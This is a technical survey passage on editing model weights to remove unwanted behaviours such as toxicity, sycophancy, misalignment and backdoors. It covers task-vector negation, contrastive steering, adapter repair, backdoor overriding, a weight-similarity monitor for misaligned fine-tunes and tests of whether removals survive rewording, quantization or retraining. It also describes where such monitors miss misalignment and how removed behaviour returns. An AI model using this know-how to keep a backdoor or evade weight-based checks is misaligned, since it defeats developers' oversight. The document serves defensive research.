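The first row shows the risk of relying on one control. Weight negation at λ = 1 kept about 98% of ImageNet accuracy, so on these averages a developer who applied the 95% rule to ImageNet alone would have approved it. The same edit removed over a sixth of the accuracy on CIFAR-100. A smaller λ would have reduced this loss, but the developer would have needed to test CIFAR-100 to know to choose one.

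The damage may come from particular tasks. When Park and Cho fine-tuned four of the models on one task at a time, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by an average of 31 points after training on traffic signs and 18 after training on house numbers, but by an average of 1.4 across the other six tasks. ImageNet accuracy barely changed. A developer can therefore test the fine-tuned model for an early indication of which abilities τ affects, and use the results to choose controls before negating τ.

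### Working through a choice of λ

Suppose a developer applies the cross-model edit and will accept losing 5% of the base model's accuracy on each control. Before the edit, the six models average 75.8% on CIFAR-100 and 72.3% on ImageNet, so accuracy may fall by at most 3.8 and 3.6 points, respectively. The edit stays within both limits at λ = 0.5 but exceeds them at λ = 1.

The second half of the edit is also much less efficient than the first. Going from 0 to 0.5 removes about 13 points of target accuracy for each point lost on ImageNet, while going from 0.5 to 1 removes only 2.5.

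Park and Cho ran a finer sweep of λ on four of the six models. The table shows how much each further increase in λ reduces the fine-tuned behaviour and the model's other performance, in percentage points.

| Increase in λ | Target | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 12.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
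| 1 to 1.25 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Beyond λ = 1, each increase lowers performance on ImageNet more than on the target, so the edit is no longer selective. Between λ = 2 and λ = 4, the target drops only 8 more points, while each control drops about 25.

On these four models, the 5% limit on ImageNet is again 3.6 points. Estimating between the tested values, we find that the edit reaches this limit at a λ of about 0.62, which removes about 25 points from the target. Removing only 20 points takes a λ of about 0.45 and lowers the ImageNet score by about 1.9 points. Removing 30 points takes a λ of about 0.83 and lowers it by about 6 points, so the developer has to accept damage beyond the limit or use another method.

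These averages can't replace a sweep on the actual model, because results vary. At λ = 1, the number of points removed from the target had a standard deviation of 18 across combinations. Subtraction removed 27.6 points from the target in OpenCLIP and lowered its CIFAR-100 score by 1.9 points. In EVA-CLIP, it removed 38.2 points from the target and lowered the CIFAR-100 score by 8.1.

### Why subtraction should work at all

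No training run produces the weights θ₀ − λτ, so it isn't obvious that they should give a working model. The usual explanation starts from a first-order expansion. Let f(x; θ) be one of the model's output scores for input x. If fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, then

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the score changes with each weight. Replacing τ with −λτ reverses the last term and multiplies it by λ. If fine-tuning raised the score of an insult from 2 to 5, for example, negation with λ = 1 should lower it to −1, and with λ = 0.5 to 0.5.

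This assumes that the score changes linearly from the fine-tuned model, through the base, to the negated model. Real networks are nonlinear, so the approximation gets worse as λ or τ grows.

A straight line would explain why the unwanted behaviour weakens, but not why other abilities survive. If fine-tuning also changed the outputs on control inputs, negation would change those outputs by a proportional amount in the opposite direction. Selective removal needs a further condition, which Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard named weight disentanglement in 2023. Each task vector should affect the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. For negation, this means

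f(x; θ₀ − λτ) = f(x; θ₀) for every x outside the task

Real models meet this condition only approximately. Fine-tuning lowered the small CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 15.2 points, so its task vectors affected inputs outside their tasks. The large model lost only 2.9 points, and negation worked much better on it.

The condition also suits image tasks better than many language behaviours. Photographs of digits and dogs are different inputs, but a model can answer the same question politely or abusively. To remove the abusive behaviour, negation has to change the model's answer to a question while preserving most of the model's knowledge about it.

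Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are close to perpendicular, and they suggest that this lets people combine the vectors with little interference. But the near-perpendicular angles are weak evidence for disentanglement, because two random vectors with hundreds of millions of entries would also be almost perpendicular, and perpendicular changes to the weights can still affect the same outputs.

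A second-order expansion of the loss, L, helps explain why small values of λ are the most selective:

L(θ₀ − λτ) ≈ L(θ₀) − λτ·∇L(θ₀) + ½λ²τᵀHτ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives. Moving along τ lowers the loss on the target task, so moving the other way raises it roughly in proportion to λ. On a control task that the base model already does well, the slope ∇L should be close to zero, which leaves mainly the λ² term. Halving λ would then halve the effect on the target but cut the damage to the control to a quarter.

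Park and Cho's sweep roughly fits this pattern, although it measured accuracy instead of loss and edited only the last layer. Doubling λ from 0.25 to 0.5, and again to 1, multiplied the drop in ImageNet accuracy by 4.5 and then 3.8, but multiplied the drop in target accuracy by only 1.8 and then 1.5.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, use a similar expansion to prove a limit on the damage. Under their assumptions, negation can raise the loss on a control task by at most LC(3/2 + ε), where L now measures how sharply that task's loss curves, C limits the squared length of the task vectors, and ε measures their overlap. The proof assumes that:

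- fine-tuning has reached a point where the gradient is zero, whereas developers often stop earlier;
- the control loss curves no more sharply than L allows throughout the region that contains the edited model, which is hard to check in a large network;
- λ is between 0 and 1.

The limit is a reason to keep task vectors short and to leave similar tasks out of the control set. It can't help with choosing λ because it is the same for every λ in that range, and it doesn't guarantee that the model forgets anything.

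### A proof for a simplified Transformer

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about forgetting without assuming that the network is linear. It considers the model θ₀ + τ₁ − λτ₂, where τ₁ is the vector for a task to keep and τ₂ is the vector for a task to remove. Each task is a yes-or-no question whose answer depends on a single pattern in the input. The similarity between the two patterns is measured by a number a between −1 and 1.

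- If the tasks are irrelevant to each other (a = 0), the model does the first task well and fails the second for any λ of zero or more, as long as λ isn't too large.
- If they are contradictory (a < 0), so that learning one makes the model worse at the other, subtraction works for λ between a small positive value and a maximum on the order of 1/a².
- If they are aligned (a > 0), the theorem doesn't guarantee success for any amount of subtraction.

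Li and colleagues tested these cases with an image Transformer that classified coloured digits as odd or even. They used the colours to control how the two tasks were related. In the aligned case, for example, odd digits were mostly red in both tasks, while in the contradictory case they were mostly red in one and mostly green in the other. The table shows the λ that gave the largest gap between the two accuracies.

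| Relation | Best λ | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model did no better than chance on the irrelevant task. In the contradictory case it was wrong 95% of the time, probably because it still used colour and the colours now pointed to the wrong answer. For aligned tasks, the best choice was not to subtract.

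The proof depends on several simplifications:

| Assumption | Where real models differ |
|---|---|
| The Transformer has one layer and one attention head | Models have many layers, and a change in one affects the input to all later ones |
| One pattern determines the answer to each task | Behaviours such as toxicity depend on many patterns and on context |
| All other parts of the input are unrelated to that pattern | Wanted and unwanted behaviours share words, grammar and facts |
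| The weights start as small random numbers | A real base model has already learned a great deal, often including the unwanted behaviour |
| The developer also adds the task vector for the ability to keep | Negation usually relies on the base model's existing abilities |

The fourth assumption limits the result most. A model with random weights can't do the second task even before subtraction, so for irrelevant tasks, λ = 0 (no subtraction) meets the theorem's criterion for successful removal. The theorem therefore shows that subtraction can leave the first task intact without teaching the model the second, but not that it removes an ability the base model already had, which is the main reason to use negation.

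The aligned case is still a useful warning, because writing malware and writing ordinary software require many of the same skills. A developer should expect removing one of these abilities while keeping the other to be harder than removing an ability unrelated to those being kept.

Li and colleagues also prove that their results hold when a rank-1 approximation replaces each task vector's matrices. Rank 1 is enough because each task has one pattern, and they expect tasks with more patterns to need a higher rank. Zeng and colleagues found that approximate task vectors can work in real image models. They compressed the vectors for eight tasks into four, reconstructed each original vector, and subtracted the result from the large CLIP model. Average target accuracy fell to 17.8% with one compression method and 27.0% with the other, while ImageNet accuracy was 72.4% and 73.4%, respectively.

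### Moving to newer language models

Zeng and colleagues list work since the GPT-2 experiments that has used negation to reduce toxicity, false statements, social bias and hallucinations in language models. Li and colleagues report that an unlearning test on Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) supported their theory, and they repeated the experiment with LoRA on Phi-3-small (7 billion parameters).

These models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. GPT-2 also had no safety training, whereas a current chat model gets its refusals and style from long post-training. That post-training may have changed how the outputs respond to movement along τ, so the first-order argument doesn't apply directly if a developer computes τ from the original pretrained model and subtracts it from the chat version. It is safer to fine-tune a copy of the chat model on the unwanted behaviour and subtract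 the resulting change in weights.

A chat model also needs different control sets. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was a reasonable control for GPT-2, but it could stay low while a chat model lost its ability to follow instructions, write code or refuse harmful requests. The CIFAR-100 result shows how much damage a single control can miss. The developer therefore needs a separate control and limit for each ability before choosing λ.

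## Removing one behaviour from a delta that carries several

Negating a task vector subtracts everything the fine-tuning taught, including any useful skills. To remove only one behaviour, a developer needs something that distinguishes it from the rest of the delta, such as examples of the opposite behaviour, a second adapter, clean training data, or knowledge of which weights produce it.

### Cancelling what two fine-tunes share

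Contrastive weight steering relies on examples of the opposite behaviour. Fierro and Roger introduced it in 2025 in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference. It has four steps:

1. Have a model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and again under a prompt that asks for the opposite.
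2. Drop the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, which gives θ₊ and θ₋.
3. Subtract one from the other to get w = θ₊ − θ₋.
4. Subtract kw from a model's weights to weaken the trait, or add it to strengthen the trait.

Both copies start from the same base, so w is also the difference between their task vectors. If both runs make a common change c, such as a new format or style, then

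τ₊ = c + b₊ and τ₋ = c + b₋, so w = b₊ − b₋

Suppose a model had only two directions, style and sycophancy, with τ₊ = (3, 1) and τ₋ = (3, −1). Negating τ₊ at λ = 1 would move the model by (−3, −1), so its style would change three times as much as its sycophancy. Subtracting half of the contrastive vector w = (0, 2) would move the model by (0, −1), which changes sycophancy by the same amount and leaves style unchanged.

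Subtracting one task vector from the other to get w cancels only what the two runs share. If the sycophantic answers are also longer than those in the other run, w will contain a change in length. Random noise from the two runs doesn't cancel either. If the noise in each run is independent and equally large, the squared sizes add, so w contains twice as much squared noise as either task vector. Matching the questions, answer lengths and training settings should reduce both problems.

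### Sycophancy, misalignment and refusal

Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering based on persona vectors, which come from the average difference in activations between answers with and without a trait. They tested both methods on sycophancy questions that were less like the training examples than those in earlier evaluations. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing an answer's substance as well as its tone.

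They also used w to repair a model after fine-tuning. In a small arithmetic task, the user suggested an answer that was always right during training, so the model could learn to copy the user. During testing, the suggested answer was always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy direction from the fine-tuned model partly corrected the copying. They report that the models kept their task gains across the repair experiments.

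To test misalignment, they steered models towards "evil" and asked them to choose between ethical and unethical actions. Weight steering carried over to direct multiple-choice answers better than activation steering did. When the models reasoned first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, but activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

The refusal experiment started with a model trained never to refuse school maths problems. It tested whether the model could be made to refuse harmful requests worded like those problems, using only examples of refusals to blatantly harmful questions. Weight steering worked, but activation steering based on the same examples did not. Mixing the examples into the maths training also generalised surprisingly well, so a developer who can still change the training run may not need weight arithmetic.

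Fierro and Roger report that weight steering gave stronger control than persona vectors before general abilities declined. However, they measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to long answers or code. The tasks were also simple, and persona vectors are only one of several activation methods.

### Why a weight edit can do more than a fixed vector

A weight edit adds ΔWx to a matrix's output, so its effect depends on the input x. A steering vector adds the same amount every time. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, worked out what this loses. They multiply an adapter by a strength s and approximate the activations h at a later layer:

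h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s·∂h/∂s

The derivative at s = 0 still depends on the input x, and averaging it over many inputs gives one steering vector. This approximation introduces two errors. The first comes from curvature, and its upper bound grows roughly with s², so doubling the strength s can quadruple the error. The second comes from averaging, and grows when different inputs need different changes. Refusing only harmful maths problems may be such a case, because the model has to treat similar-looking inputs differently.

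Vectors computed this way controlled behaviour more accurately than existing activation methods did, so part of activation steering's weakness may come from how researchers choose the vectors.

Weight edits and steering also act on different parts of a Transformer block's output. The block passes on x + F(x), its input plus a computed change. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that editing the block's weights alters only F(x), while steering after the block acts on the whole sum. Each can therefore produce changes the other can't, and training both together did better than either alone.

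Activation steering may still be the better choice when examples are scarce. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compared two activation methods with LoRA for making Llama 3.1 8B more truthful. LoRA did substantially worse at every dataset size and reduced the model's general ability more. But the comparison used ordinary LoRA training, without a second adapter to cancel unwanted changes, so it isn't a direct test of contrastive steering.

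### Similarity to an "evil" direction as a monitor

The same subtraction can help monitor new fine-tunes. Let w_evil be the contrastive vector for evil behaviour, and τ the task vector of a fine-tuned model. Their cosine similarity should be higher if fine-tuning pushed the model towards evil behaviour. Unlike Weight Watch, this check doesn't require running the model.

Fierro and Roger tried this check on models trained on data known to cause emergent misalignment and on control models. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished the two groups. Fierro and Roger call this evidence preliminary, but the check could be very useful because it could flag a model whose misbehaviour hasn't yet appeared in any test.

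The choice of direction matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the updates of three misaligned models with the direction that most steeply raises a measure of misalignment at the original weights. The cosine similarities were 0.0028 to 0.0037. A single training step on ordinary chat scored higher, so a monitor based on this direction would have ranked harmless training as more suspicious. A long training run needn't follow the initially steepest direction, so the result doesn't rule out w_evil, which comes from completed fine-tunes.

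Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They find no general misalignment direction that transfers across emergently misaligned models, and conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. If they are right, a direction built from personality questions should miss some misaligned models. Their finding conflicts with that of Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who found similar directions. Differences in models and measurements may explain some of the disagreement.

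A developer using such a monitor should calibrate it on known good and bad fine-tunes of the same base model. Even then, low similarity is weak evidence of safety. The training examples cover only misalignment that people can recognise, and the method would miss misalignment that comes from a model's reasoning at run time without a corresponding change in its weights.

### Subtracting part of an adapter

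An earlier approach compares an unwanted adapter with a useful one and subtracts only the difference. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, trained an "expert" adapter on ordinary instructions and "anti-expert" adapters on false answers or toxic text. (This is a different group from the one that developed LoRA.) They noticed that even an anti-expert has useful abilities, since inventing a convincing falsehood requires fluent writing. Their method, extraction-before-subtraction, works on each row of ΔW separately:

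1. Scale the expert row v₊ and the anti-expert row v₋ to length one, and add them to get a shared direction.
2. Project v₋ onto this direction, and treat the result as general ability.
3. Treat the remainder, e, as the unwanted part.
4. Replace the expert row with v₊ − λe.

For v₊ = (4, 3) and v₋ = (4, −3), the shared direction is (1, 0), and the remainder of v₋ is (0, −3). Subtracting this remainder from v₊ with λ = 1 gives the new row (4, 6), which keeps the shared component of 4. Subtracting v₋ directly would give (0, 6).

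Working through the algebra gives a simpler description. For any two rows that don't point in exactly opposite directions,

v₊ − λe = (1 + λ|v₋| / 2|v₊|)v₊ − (λ/2)v₋

The method therefore subtracts half as much of the anti-expert as direct subtraction, and also strengthens the expert. If the rows have equal length, λ = 2 gives 2v₊ − v₋. This may explain why the text stays fluent at high λ, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from strengthening the expert. Scaling up the expert adapter alone would be a useful control.

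The formula's first term only rescales the rows of the expert's B matrix, so two rank-16 adapters always give a result of rank 32 or less. This also removes a drawback that Hu and colleagues list, that the result may have too high a rank to store as a small adapter.

They tested the method on LLaMA-7B. The truthfulness and toxicity columns use different anti-experts.

| Version | Truthful answers | Toxic responses, out of 200 |
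|---|---|---|
| Expert adapter | 31.3% | 25 |
| Direct subtraction, best λ | 32.3% | 20 |
| Extraction-before-subtraction, λ = 1 | 33.7% | 18 |
| Extraction-before-subtraction, best λ | 34.6% | 12 |

The gains are modest, and the difference between 12 and 20 toxic responses could be chance. With an expert trained on another instruction dataset, the best λ raised truthfulness only from 25.0% to 25.5%. Direct subtraction produced repetitive text at λ = 0.6 and above, including an answer that kept explaining why tortoises are faster than hares. The clearest advantage of extraction-before-subtraction is that it didn't do this at any tested strength.

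*C-ΔΘ* (2026) restricts the contrastive difference θ₊ − θ₋ to weights that an attribution method links to the behaviour. It is meant to make a model refuse chosen kinds of harmful request without refusing harmless ones. On Gemma 3 4B, an unrestricted contrastive edit came close to C-ΔΘ's refusal rates in all five harmful categories when scaled up to 1.5. Choosing the weights adds a step that can fail, because the attribution can miss a part of the model that matters only for prompts outside the examples.

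### Deleting or shrinking singular directions

Singular value decomposition is another way to split a delta, into rank-one pieces of the form σuvᵀ. Subtracting a piece removes it, and reducing its σ shrinks it. This needs no second adapter, but the inspector has to find the right piece, and the behaviour has to be largely confined to it.

Singular directions are always perpendicular, so they can't match the directions of two behaviours that aren't perpendicular to each other. Suppose a skill and a backdoor each add a piece of strength 1 to a 2 × 2 matrix. The skill's input and output directions are both (1, 0), and the backdoor's are both (0.71, 0.71). The combined matrix has singular values of about 1.71 and 0.29. Its top direction lies halfway between those of the skill and the backdoor, so deleting the top piece would remove most of both.

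Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, train a LoRA adapter on clean data to try to override a backdoor in the base model, which doesn't require finding the backdoor's directions. Ordinary LoRA rarely overrides it. In their RoBERTa test with the trigger "mn", the attack still succeeded on 99.7% of triggered film reviews after LoRA training, compared with 13.8% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was also unreliable, with attack success rates from 9% to 100% across their tests.

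They explain LoRA's failure by the strength and direction of its update. For a linear classifier, the update overrides the backdoor when its scale s (normally α/r) exceeds

s* = [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the top singular values of the base matrix and of BA. The other terms measure how strongly the trigger pushes the base model toward the attacker's label (ρ_bd), how strongly the update pushes the model toward the correct label on clean inputs (ρ_cl), and how much the trigger can change the update's effect (ρ_tr). If σ_pre is 20, σ_Δ is 0.5, and the three ρ values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the threshold is 2 × 40 = 80. Reducing ρ_tr to zero lowers the threshold to 48.

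The formula holds if ρ_bd is the trigger's exact strength. The assumption as printed makes ρ_bd only a lower bound on that strength, so the true threshold could be higher. Setting ρ_bd to 1, its maximum, gives a safe value.

RoRA makes three changes to LoRA. It randomly drops about 10% of the pretrained weights during training so that the adapter has to learn more of the task, and it penalises overlap between the adapter's directions and the base model's. After training, it scales each update so that its top singular value matches that of the base matrix.

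On Llama with the "mn" trigger, RoRA cut attack success on film reviews from 100% with ordinary LoRA to 2.3%, while accuracy fell from 95.9% to 93.7%. It worked less well on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where attacks triggered by a full sentence still succeeded 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa.

The rescaling may also do harm that these accuracy tests can't detect. It makes the update about as strong as the base matrix's leading direction, and Xie and Alanwar found that adapters create intruder dimensions near that level. Shuttleworth and colleagues linked intruder dimensions to forgetting, so a developer should also test abilities unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

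### When there is no adapter to detach

Sometimes the unwanted behaviour is in the published model itself. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (Noël, ICML 2026) examined eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, sycophancy depended on the strongest singular directions of a single MLP matrix.

Compressing the top direction of that matrix steadily reduced how often the model sided with the user in a forced choice. Amplifying it made the model sycophantic on neutral prompts. Together, these results are good evidence that the matrix influences the behaviour.

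Noël selects the layer from the weights alone, using a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) computed from the layer's singular values. The edit's strength should stay well below 1/SNR. The method needs no training or contrasting examples. On one model, Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. More aggressive compression harmed other abilities, probably because a pretrained matrix's strongest directions serve many purposes.

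Other studies make it doubtful that sycophancy has a single location. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering attention heads reduced it more than steering MLP outputs did. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding a few activation directions to neutral runs reproduced 98% of the shift for one kind of sycophancy and 86% for another. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%, which suggests that the model represents sycophancy redundantly. These studies edited activations and measured different forms of sycophancy, so they don't directly contradict Noël. One matrix could be a good place to intervene even if other parts of the model can also produce the behaviour.

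An edit that removes the target behaviour can also remove behaviour worth keeping. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) scored individual weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by how much removing each would suppress sycophancy and how much it would disturb other behaviour. It found that sycophancy shares weights with the general ability to revise an answer given new information. A model edited to stop deferring to users who are wrong might therefore also ignore valid corrections, so the control set should include conversations in which the user correctly points out a mistake.

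Retraining a small part of the model carries a similar risk. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) corrected sycophancy by training only a few neurons, but warns that it is easy to train them too much or too little and cause catastrophic forgetting.

### Mixing with clean weights

If a developer has the clean base model, fine-mixing can weaken a backdoor without locating it. The developer mixes the backdoored weights with the clean ones, then trains the result on clean data. Averaging the two models with a share m of clean weights gives

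(1 − m)(W₀ + ΔW) + mW₀ = W₀ + (1 − m)ΔW

Mixing alone shrinks the whole delta, including the useful skill. The training afterwards makes the removal selective, because it rebuilds the skill without giving the model new examples of the backdoor.

Sun and colleagues tried fine-mixing and two other repairs on one backdoored film-review adapter from the PEFTGuard study:

| Version | Attack success | Accuracy on clean reviews |
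|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter | 100% | 96.88% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on clean data | 9.80% | 93.92% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0% | 64.56% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

Without an attack, the measured success rate is 4.60%, because a classifier sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake. Fine-mixing was 2.6 points above this baseline, and supervised fine-tuning was 5.2 points above.

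DPO went below it, which suggests overcorrection. The attacker's answer was "positive", and the repaired model may have learned to avoid that word. If half of the clean reviews were positive, a model that classified every negative review correctly but only 29% of the positive ones would score about 64.5%. DPO also needs examples that pair the trigger with correct answers, so the defender must already know the trigger.

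The trial tested only one adapter and one trigger, so it can't show that fine-mixing is generally the best repair. Anyone who can use fine-mixing also has the clean base model and some clean data, and could train a replacement adapter instead. PADBench's benign film-review adapters for Llama-2-7B average 97.0% accuracy, slightly higher than the repaired adapter. Fine-mixing makes most sense when there is too little clean data to train a good replacement.

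### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Main limit on selectivity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive weight steering | Examples of the behaviour and its opposite | Removes any other difference between the two sets | Sycophancy, misalignment and refusal, in simple tasks |
| Extraction-before-subtraction | An expert and an anti-expert adapter | Assumes that shared directions are useful | Modest gains in truthfulness and toxicity on LLaMA-7B |
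| Deleting singular directions | A way to identify the right directions | One direction can serve several behaviours | Shuttleworth and colleagues' tests on forgetting, not backdoors |
| RoRA | Clean task data | Overrides the backdoor without deleting it | Two triggers, three tasks and three models, with mixed results |
| Compressing one matrix | The model's weights | The matrix also supports other abilities | Sycophancy in ten of eleven models |
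| Fine-mixing | The clean base model and clean task data | Weakens the whole delta before retraining | One backdoored adapter |

Contrastive weight steering is the best starting point for a trait that people can describe and demonstrate, because the examples define what to remove and the method has worked on prompts unlike those examples. It is a poor fit for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, since the developer can't produce examples of the behaviour. In that case, training a clean replacement is safer than trying to save the old adapter, and fine-mixing is the fallback when clean data is scarce.

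## Checking that the behaviour is gone

A developer who has detached an adapter, negated a task vector or repaired part of a delta still has to check the result. What counts as success depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop insulting customers may only need to check how it behaves in ordinary conversations, while someone who publishes a model's weights has to consider whether other people could restore the behaviour with more training.

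### Three standards

A removal can aim for one of three standards, in increasing order of strength:

- Absence: the behaviour no longer appears on ordinary prompts.
- Equivalence: the model's outputs match those of a reference model that never trained on the behaviour.
- Durability: the outputs match, and the behaviour is also no easier to relearn than in the reference model.

This order assumes that the reference model doesn't show the behaviour. For example, detaching a toxic adapter from GPT-2 restores the base model, which already wrote some toxic text.

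Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, show that removing a behaviour from a model can leave it very different from a model that never learned it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of news articles, tried to make it forget one set, and compared the result with a copy fine-tuned only on the other. The scores measure word overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Copying removed articles | Questions on removed articles | Questions on kept articles |
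|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Negated task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

Gradient ascent removed the model's knowledge of the articles, but only by making the model unusable. The reference model, which had never seen the removed articles, still scored 33.1 on them, probably because a plausible guess shares words with the right answer, so zero is the wrong target. Adding training on the kept articles brought the score on the removed ones close to the reference's, but halved the score on the kept ones. Matching the reference on one measure therefore doesn't show that a model is equivalent to it.

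A model may also relearn a behaviour quickly even when its outputs match those of a model that never learned it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The originally bilingual model's weights must have kept something that helped it learn Korean but didn't show in its outputs.

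### Which removals can meet which standard

If only the adapter's training taught the behaviour, the base model is the reference for checking removal. Detaching the adapter from an unchanged base restores the base model's exact weights, so the result meets the standards of equivalence and durability without any test. Copies of the adapter may remain, however, and anyone who still has the file can load it again.

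Negation usually targets something the base model learned in pretraining. The result should then be compared with a model pretrained without the relevant data, but such a model rarely exists. Negation can also overshoot. In one case, it pushed a CLIP model's accuracy on handwritten digits below chance.

| Removal | Absence | Equivalence | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detaching from an unchanged base | Yes, unless the base shows the behaviour | Exact | Exact |
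| Deleting a part planned for removal | Mostly | Close to data filtering in small models | Matched data filtering in one small model |
| Unlearning, then training a fresh model on the outputs | Mostly | Depends on the unlearned model | Close to the reference in some small-model tests |
| Negation | Sometimes | Failed in *MUSE* | Apparently untested |
| Contrastive steering, fine-mixing, RoRA | Partly | Not shown | Not shown |

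Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a version that needs less. They added noise to the unlearned model's weights, then trained it to reproduce the outputs it gave before the noise was added. At the strongest setting, this removed the behaviour as durably as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computation.

### The tests, in order

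The tester should run the same tests on the model before removal, the edited model and, if possible, a reference. The cheapest tests come first, so that a failed removal doesn't reach the expensive ones:

1. Target prompts. These should be prompts that nobody used to make the edit or choose λ. If the behaviour appears on none of 200 independent prompts, its true rate on such prompts could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence).
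2. Paraphrases and other languages. The tester asks for the same thing in different words, formats and languages, because an edit may have suppressed only the wording in its training examples.
3. Control abilities. These are the skills that the edit was supposed to leave alone, each with a limit set in advance. They need retesting after every further removal. In *MUSE*, four removals in a row by gradient ascent and related methods tended to damage the model more each time.
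4. Neighbouring behaviours. These resemble the target but should not have moved, such as blunt criticism when the target is insults. The limit on damage that Zeng and colleagues prove for negation gets looser as task vectors overlap more, so abilities whose vectors have a high cosine similarity with τ are good candidates.
5. Known triggers. If the tester knows a backdoor's trigger, the test should include close variations and compare the attack success rate with that of a clean model, which may not be zero.
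6. Relearning. The tester fine-tunes the edited model and the reference on the behaviour, and counts the steps or examples each needs to show it again.

The first five should use the numerical precision at which people will run the model.

### Bringing answers back by rewording

In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested negated models and five other kinds of unlearned model. They took questions that a model had answered correctly before unlearning but not afterwards, and found the words in each question that had contributed most to the correct answer. They then added a sentence telling the model to focus on some of those words, and tried different selections. This sentence gave no new information about the answer.

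For the negated models, this recovered 83.3% of the lost answers about news, 50.0% of those about books and 65.2% of those on a multiple-choice test. Sampling several answers to the original question recovered 66.7%, 33.3% and 41.0%, respectively.

The four percentages for news and books are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were very few lost answers to recover. Trying many versions of a multiple-choice question will also produce some correct answers by luck. Running the same search on a model that had never learned the material would show how many. Even so, the results are good evidence that a wrong answer to one wording doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

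Another useful check is to test in a different format from the one used for unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) unlearned facts written as plain text and tested for them with multiple-choice questions, because they aimed to remove the facts and not just one way of stating them.

### Rounding the weights

Many users compress a model to 4-bit weights to save memory, and this alone can undo a removal. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models unlearned with methods that protect other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and that this rose to 83% after 4-bit compression.

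The cause is the size of the edit. With N bits, the gap between neighbouring values in a block of weights is roughly

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, the gap between rounded values is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3 at 4 bits, so the edit disappears, but they remain distinct at 8 bits. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a change of 0.02 has an 80% chance of vanishing at 4 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that when enough weights lose their edits this way, the compressed unlearned model becomes nearly identical to the compressed original.

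This reasoning depends only on how far the weights moved, so it should also apply to negation with a small λ. It doesn't apply to detaching an adapter, which leaves no edit that compression could erase.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, studied whether unlearning stored in a LoRA adapter survives simulated rounding of the adapter to 4 bits. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions about invented authors. When the unlearning method was gradient ascent, rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8% to 26.2%. This didn't happen when they merged the adapter into the model before compressing it, so the tester has to check the model in the form people will use.

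They also designed a method that kept accuracy on the forgotten questions below 5% at every precision. But accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to still answer was also below 5%, compared with more than 50% for the other methods. Their 8-bit results look unreliable, because accuracy was exactly zero even for methods that hadn't made the model forget anything at higher precision.

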